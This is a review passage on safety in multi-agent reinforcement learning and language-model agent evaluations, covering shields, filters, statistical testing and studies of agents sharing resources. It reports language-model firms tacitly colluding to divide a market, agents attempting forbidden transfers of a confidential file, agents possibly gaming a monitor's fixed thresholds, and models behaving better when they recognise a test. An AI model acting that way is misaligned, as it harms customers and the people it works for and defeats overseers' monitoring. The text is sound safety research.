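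An algorithm that assigns right of way may give it to the wrong robot. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this with contracts. Each agent promises to meet a local temporal-logic requirement, and the others may rely on that promise. For example, if Robot 2 promises to go slow, Robot 1 may go fast. Before training, an algorithm searches for sets of promises that together guarantee safety and that the agents can always keep. During training, a second algorithm tries these sets and favours those that earn the team more reward.

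In one test, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs through. The runner must always be able to get back out. An ordinary separate shield has to allow for a helper walking off, so it keeps the runner out. With a contract, the helpers must stay on their plates, so the runner can go in. In three of the six test environments, no ordinary separate shield could enforce the chosen requirement. But the search for contracts takes a lot of computation. In the largest cases, it examined up to 12,001 sets of promises and certified at most 390. The method also assumes a cooperative team, and a promise from another company's robot offers little assurance if its owner can replace the software.

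Other recent work relaxes what the agents or designers must know:

- *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also lets agents rely on each other's guarantees, but only in a fixed order without circles.
- Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, drop the requirement that all agents observe the same information. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also deals with agents that each see only part of the situation.
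- Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learn the shield when nobody has supplied a model or a safety requirement.
- Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, compute as wide a set of safe actions as they can for systems such as cars and trains, whose positions and speeds change continuously. Every strategy within the set wins whatever the opponent does.

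### Adding the filter before or after training

Using a filter during training prevents accidents while the agents learn and lets them adapt to its interventions. The corridor robots, for example, can adapt if they train with the layer that slows one of them. Consistent with this, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found that on three of their four maps, agents trained with the central shield received more reward and needed fewer steps than agents trained without one.

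When the safety filter rejected an action, Melcer and colleagues trained their grid agents on two records, one of the replacement action with its real result and one of the rejected action with an extra penalty of 10. Without the second record, an agent could keep proposing unsafe moves and rely on the filter to correct them. Even with it, the agent has never experienced a collision, so an operator should not assume that the filter can be removed later.

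A filter added after training is easier to try and works with any policy, but the agents may then block each other. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, tested a similar case by putting a filter on a simple, untrained controller that drives each agent straight at its goal. Like a policy trained without a filter, this controller made no allowance for the filter's corrections. The table gives the share of agents that stayed safe for the whole run, followed by the share that also reached their goals.

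| Task | No filter | Filter only | Filter and trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 32% / 32% | 98% / 49% | 99.8% / 87% |
| Reach assigned goals | 62% / 60% | 99% / 71% | 99.7% / 72% |
| Form a line | 33% / 33% | 97% / 48% | 99.7% / 86% |
| Assigned goals, bicycle-like steering | 61% / 59% | 97% / 55% | 98.6% / 65% |
| Drones, simple physics | 74% / 40% | 99.6% / 43% | 99.8% / 94% |
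| Drones, realistic physics | 74% / 74% | 99% / 95% | 99.9% / 99% |

The filter alone kept almost every agent safe, but in four of the six tasks about half or fewer reached their goals, often because they got stuck. With bicycle-like steering, fewer agents succeeded than without a filter.

### A trained planner above a fixed controller

The last column shows Guo and colleagues' full method, published in June 2026. Every eight steps, each agent's trained planner picks a nearby target position. A fixed controller steers the agent towards it and corrects any motion that would break a limit. The planner trains with the controller in place, so it can learn to send one agent around another before they meet head-on.

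For each limit, let $g$ be zero or less when the agent is safe. The controller adds a variable $\mu$ for the room that is left and keeps

$$g + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu > 0.$$

The rate at which $\mu$ can change falls to zero as $\mu$ does, so $\mu$ never reaches zero. This has a similar effect to a barrier function. The set of points where the equation holds is the *constraint manifold*, and the controller removes the part of the proposed motion that would leave the manifold. It uses a direct formula, while the usual barrier-function filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step. Guo and colleagues estimate that using the formula cuts a full training run from about 137 hours to about 9.

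The gap that two agents must keep grows with their closing speed $v$, because it includes a braking distance of $v^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is their combined braking capacity. For the earlier pair of robots, which drive towards each other at 2 metres per second each, the braking distance is 4 metres.

The proof of safety assumes that the agents start safe, that each controls only its own motion, and that each can see the positions and velocities of everything nearby. It also assumes that a correction within the motors' power exists, and that an agent moving in a plane is at no more than two of its limits at once. This last assumption fails if three others hem the agent in. Because the required gap depends on closing speed, the controller also needs to know the other agents' current accelerations to cancel their effect exactly. The assumptions do not seem to cover this, and the other agents are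 choosing their accelerations at the same moment.

Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations, under 2%, to running the controller in discrete steps, observation errors, too many limits applying at once, and each agent considering only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles. They also argue that a fixed controller makes learning stable because the planner's actions always have the same effects. This is true of the team's joint action, but each planner still has to adapt to the others as they learn.

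The method scaled well in simulation. The researchers trained it with three agents and three obstacles (six for the drones), then tested it with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. The safety rate stayed close to 100%, while the learned methods they compared it with became much less safe. Small shortfalls matter more as the number of agents grows. With 21 agents, a rate of 99.5% would still mean about one agent breaking a limit in every ten runs. The safety rate also doesn't measure whether agents reach their goals. With assigned goals, the planner raised the success rate by only one percentage point over the filter alone.

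Guo and colleagues note that the controller is less suitable for tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as carrying objects. The braking distance, like Li and Azizan's safe region, depends on both agents braking, which a robot from another company may not do.

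## Testing the finished system, including language-model agents

Operators also have to test the finished system, with its trained policies, filters and communication links in place, because a proof holds only for the model it assumes and a safety filter handles only the situations its designers anticipated. A sensible order is to measure how often the agents meet each constraint in normal operation, then retrain one agent to see whether it would gain by misbehaving, then change its partners and surroundings, and finally disturb its sensors and motors.

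### Measuring how often each constraint holds

Suppose the agents meet a constraint in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this share is likely to be from the true probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives a 95% confidence interval of $\pm\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is about ±0.043 for 1,000 runs. Halving the width takes four times as many runs.

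In the corridor, this margin reduces what the robots can earn. The best independent policies have a near miss on exactly half of all trips, which is the limit, so no number of test trips could show that they stay within it. With 1,000 trips, the whole interval is below 1/2 only if the measured rate is at most 0.457. Robots with a true rate of 0.457 would earn only 3.02 and would still fail the test about half the time. With 100,000 trips, the margin shrinks to 0.0043. Robots that each go fast with probability 0.7 would then almost always pass, and they earn 3.07. More testing therefore lets the operator run closer to the limit.

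Hoeffding's bound is loose when violations are rare. If the true violation rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ runs without a violation is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. A thousand clean runs therefore bound the rate at about 0.3% with 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's interval only bounds it at 4.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator needs about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one has a violation. The fleet that can accept a collision risk of 1 in 365,000 per trip would need about 1.1 million clean trips, or three years at 1,000 trips a day.

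Certifying several constraints together requires wider confidence intervals than certifying each one alone. With $k$ separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as $k$ times 5%. The operator can keep this chance at or below 5% by giving each interval an error probability of $0.05/k$.

| Constraints certified together | Interval from 1,000 runs | Clean runs to show that each rate is below 1 in 10,000 |
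|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.043 | 30,000 |
| 5 | ±0.051 | 46,000 |
| 10 | ±0.055 | 53,000 |
| 100 | ±0.064 | 76,000 |

The operator can avoid the wider intervals by counting a run as a failure if it breaks any constraint, but the result then doesn't show which constraint is the problem.

These calculations require independent runs. A thousand steps of one run count as only one run, as do the results of three agents acting in it. The result applies only to the team the operator tested, so a second team trained by the same method needs its own test.

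### Retraining one agent at a time

The next test is to freeze every agent except one, train that one further, and measure its gain and the change in safety. This is worth doing twice, once with the safety limit in force to test whether the joint policy is a generalised Nash equilibrium, and once for reward alone to measure how much the system relies on enforcement.

With the limit in force, neither corridor robot can gain from any of the three joint policies below. Without it, the results are very different:

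| Joint policy | Return before | Near misses before | Return after retraining Robot 1 for reward alone | Near misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Each fast with probability 0.707 | 3.09 | 0.5 | 3.41 | 0.71 |
| Robot 1 fast half the time, Robot 2 always | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |

"Both slow" looks completely stable only because one robot changes at a time. If agents might cooperate to break the rules, the operator should also retrain them in groups.

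A measured gain from retraining shows that a joint policy is unstable. Finding no gain is only weak evidence of stability, because retraining may miss a better strategy, as it did in Adalat and colleagues' capture game. Trying several learning methods and starting points makes such a miss less likely.

### Changing the partners and the surroundings

Agents that are safe with the partners they trained with may be unsafe with others. Suppose the operator trains two pairs of corridor robots by letting them take turns. In one pair, Robot 1 goes fast on 83% of trips and Robot 2 on 60%. In the other pair, the rates are reversed. Both pairs are exactly at the near-miss limit. If a repair shop then puts the two faster robots together, they earn 3.42, more than either original pair, but they break the limit with 0.69 near misses per trip.

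The operator should also vary the number of agents, as Zhang and colleagues did, and vary crowding separately, because 20 robots in a large hall may meet less often than five in a corridor.

Trained agents can perform much worse when the map varies. Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, put two agents on a small grid with one food tile that only one agent could use at a time. Each agent earned points when it let the other eat and lost points when it went hungry. With one learning method, the agents scored an average of −3.6 when every training and test episode used the same layout. When layouts varied and the test layouts were new, the same method scored −89.8, slightly worse than moving at random. Simple handwritten rules scored 48.5 and 41.5 in the same two conditions, so the new layouts were not much harder.

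### Disturbing observations and actions

Sensors and motors sometimes fail, so the operator should add errors on purpose and measure the effect on every constraint. Suppose each corridor robot follows its best independent policy, but its brake sticks on 5% of the trips where the policy selects slow. Each robot then goes fast on 72.2% of trips. Near misses rise from 0.5 to 0.52 per trip, and the return from 3.09 to 3.12.

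*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern in simulated teams, where small disturbances to what a few agents observe can raise the safety cost while task reward stays normal. Monitoring only reward would miss this. Comparing the observed safety cost with the cost that the trained system predicts would probably be a better way to detect it.

### What standard benchmarks measure

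Researchers usually report results on shared sets of tasks. In some of Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* tasks, different agents control different parts of a simulated body, which has a speed limit. The designers set these limits by experiment, and only for eight ways of dividing bodies among agents. Other tasks limit the joints of robotic hands, because excessive control can damage real hardware. Still others combine different kinds of robot in a setting like an automated warehouse.

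Tasks in which each agent controls part of one body are good for comparing training methods on physical limits. But these agents have no conflicting interests, so the tasks can't be used to test whether an agent would exploit a cautious partner. They also leave out fairness, privacy and collusion. When the speed limit is chosen by experiment, scores can rank methods, but a low score doesn't correspond to any known level of harm.

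### Language-model agents sharing a resource

Many newer agents are language models that receive their goals and rules as text. No payoff table determines their behavior, so almost all the evidence about it comes from tests.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, an early test in which agents share a lake of fish, a pasture, or an environment that their factories pollute. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the basic setup as five copies of one model over 12 simulated months. In the fishery, each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the group talks. If the fish doubled each month up to 100 tonnes, for example, the five agents could together catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they caught 60 tonnes a month, the lake would be empty in the third month. Keeping the catch sustainable is a shared constraint, and at first nothing punishes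 an agent for breaking it.

Most of the models tested in GovSim failed, with survival rates below 54%, according to the *Research Line* project page of EuroSafe, a research group. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of overuse. It also notes that GovSim gives all agents the same role and rights. The paper's own simulation gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool.

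In a later version, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses groups of three or five agents and varies who is connected to whom in the larger groups. The agents run on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or LLaMA-3.3-70B. The study measures inequality and overuse as well as survival. Measuring inequality is important because a group could keep its lake alive by letting one member take nearly all the fish.

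In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote enforceable rules as short programs and voted on them. A rule could fine an agent for overfishing, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the hardest setting, fishing alone could not support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

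*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests choices in much smaller games. Starting from more than 1,600 descriptions of AI risks, it builds two-player games with two options each, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between armies developing autonomous weapons. Leading models did not make the socially best choice in 39% of scenarios, and changing the rules of the game improved outcomes by up to 31%. Games this small cannot show how behaviour drifts over a long task.

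### Balancing several objectives over time

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on longer tasks, with 10 runs of 100 steps per model on each task. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. It earned a point for each unit it added, but lost 10 points for each unit of deviation whenever a quantity was more than 10 away from the target. It saw these rewards and penalties separately after every step.

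In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to the target for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity, which finished 227 above the target. Its last action gained 9 points and lost 2,270. In another run, the second quantity finished almost 11,000 above the target. Both models mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to control, so they could do the basic task.

Another task rewarded steady progress on two goals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon put all its effort into the first goal and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped but didn't prevent such failures.

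Pihlakas and Kuriakose report patterns rather than failure rates, and some runs went well throughout. Both models are small and old, and each acted alone. Even so, the runs are a warning against relying on penalties to enforce a rule, because penalties work only if the agent responds to them. GPT-4o mini was shown a large penalty at every step and continued anyway.

Pihlakas also tested GPT-4o mini on the grid tasks, but ran only one trial per task. With new layouts, it scored 11.4 on food sharing, while the trained agents all scored below −80. On a map with wandering predators, it scored −67, while an agent moving at random scored −4. One trial is far too few to estimate a failure rate. Pihlakas saw trained agents that did very well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. A single trial would usually miss such failures, and an average could hide them.

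### Written bans and enforced sanctions

In 2024 Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo run two competing firms. Each firm repeatedly chose how much of two products to sell, and total supply set the prices, as in a Cournot market, a standard economic model. When each firm could make a different product more cheaply, they divided the market in all ten runs, although they could not talk to each other. Often one firm sold about 80 units of a product and the other sold 5.

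In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used this market to compare a written ban on collusion with enforced sanctions. They ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. One group of firms had no rule, and another had the ban in its prompts. For the third group, a program monitored the market and applied a *governance graph*. This is a public list of the states a firm can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and of what moves it from one to another. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

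The researchers measured market division by summing the squares of the firms' market shares. The sum is 0.5 for an equal split between two firms, 0.89 for a split of 80 to 5, and 1 for a monopoly. They also measured how far each firm specialised in one product, and compared both measures with the competitive equilibrium for the same costs. Each condition had 90 runs.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
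|---|---|---|---|
| Severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe market division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written ban had little effect overall, and the average score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score for all six pairs but did not make the firms fully compliant. The program issued 427 fines and took action in 81 of the 90 runs.

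The program monitored largely the same measures that the researchers used to score the result. Two firms that each sold half of a monopolist's output of both products would have equal shares and a low score, although customers would pay the monopoly price. Total profit did fall, from about 79,800 without a rule to 66,800 with sanctions, but fines account for part of the drop. The sanctioned firms also received a notice every round with their status and advice on recovering, which may have helped too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

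A written rule did much better in a test in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent had a confidential file and had to choose who would process it. Sending it to an outside specialist without approval earned 10 points but was forbidden. Using the specialist with approval earned 9 points, and doing the work internally earned between 2 and 10. The models tested were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2.

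| Condition | Violations in 384 episodes |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

Under the detailed rule, summarising or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction, and the agent must use an internal route or request approval. All 22 failures of the first guard happened because ordinary edits could change the label the guard relied on. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them.

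The two conditions without violations were not equally safe. The agents never attempted a forbidden transfer with the detailed rule, but they did in 51 episodes with the second guard. The guard blocked every attempt, and the agents completed the task properly in 44 of those episodes. Those attempts would become violations if the guard failed, so a test should count attempts as well as violations.

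The test found no violations with the detailed rule, but the true violation rate could still be about 1%. Only one agent made decisions in each episode, so the test provides little evidence about how several agents influence each other.

The written rule worked here but not in the market, perhaps because the agent had less to lose by obeying it. With approval, the agent gave up only one point out of ten, while a firm that obeyed the ban gave up the extra profit from dividing the market in every round. The file rule also forbids a single recognisable action, whereas market division is a pattern over many rounds that depends on both firms. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so this is only a plausible reading. But it fits the theory, since a rule that exists only in the prompt depends on agents respecting a limit even when they would gain by breaking it.

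### How the wording of a rule matters

Telling agents about a limit can also lead them to request the full amount. In another test by Abdullah X, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no request could exceed 30. Some agents needed less than 30. When they worked for their own owners, showing them the cap raised the number of requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256. When they worked for the good of the group, the number rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero.

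Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, kept the agents and the task fixed and changed only the rule for who bears the consequences of failure. Three agents with 12 units between them had to contribute enough to a common fund. If they fell short, the rule determined which agents were eliminated. Seven models played 33,924 games. The table shows the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models.

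| Model | All eliminated, but only at the end | Poorest eliminated each round | Richest eliminated each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 46% | 58% |

Changing the rule alone moved this share by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rule's wording also affected the outcome, even when the payoffs stayed the same. With GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games when the rule named it as the loser and in 22% when the rule did not. In repeated games, leaving the loser unnamed only delayed this effect, because the agents inferred the rule from earlier eliminations.

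This is a very stylised game, and the percentages would not carry over to real systems. The differences between models matter more to an operator, because a rule tested with one model may fail with its replacement. The count of clean runs therefore has to restart after each model upgrade.

### What simulations cannot show

An operator usually can't retrain another company's language model, so it has to instruct a test model to behave badly instead. This can understate the danger, because real adversaries may be more persistent than a model following such instructions. In a forum post on *system level safety evaluations*, researchers describe varying the share of adversarial agents in a group from 0% to 90%. The agents drifted back towards cooperation despite their instructions, and the group's institutions broke down only when the adversarial share was very high.

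Language models are also imperfect substitutes for people. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison with twenty sets of human data in which even the strongest models matched human behaviour only modestly. A simulated merge with language models as drivers would therefore be weak evidence about real traffic. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in use. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raise this problem for evaluations in general.

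Misconduct can be harder to score than a collision. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, placed agents in government roles under different authority structures and used a written rubric to score rule-breaking and abuse. They argue that developers should establish integrity before deployment rather than assume it. Applying a rubric requires judgement, so scoring errors add to the uncertainty from a limited number of runs.

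Statistical confidence does not solve any of these problems. Thirty thousand simulated runs without a violation bound the violation rate only for the situations and partners that the simulator includes. If the simulated robots always brake and a real one sometimes doesn't, more simulated runs will only make the operator more confident in a wrong estimate. A supervised trial with a few real robots can reveal such differences, especially if the operator counts near misses, which are more frequent than collisions.
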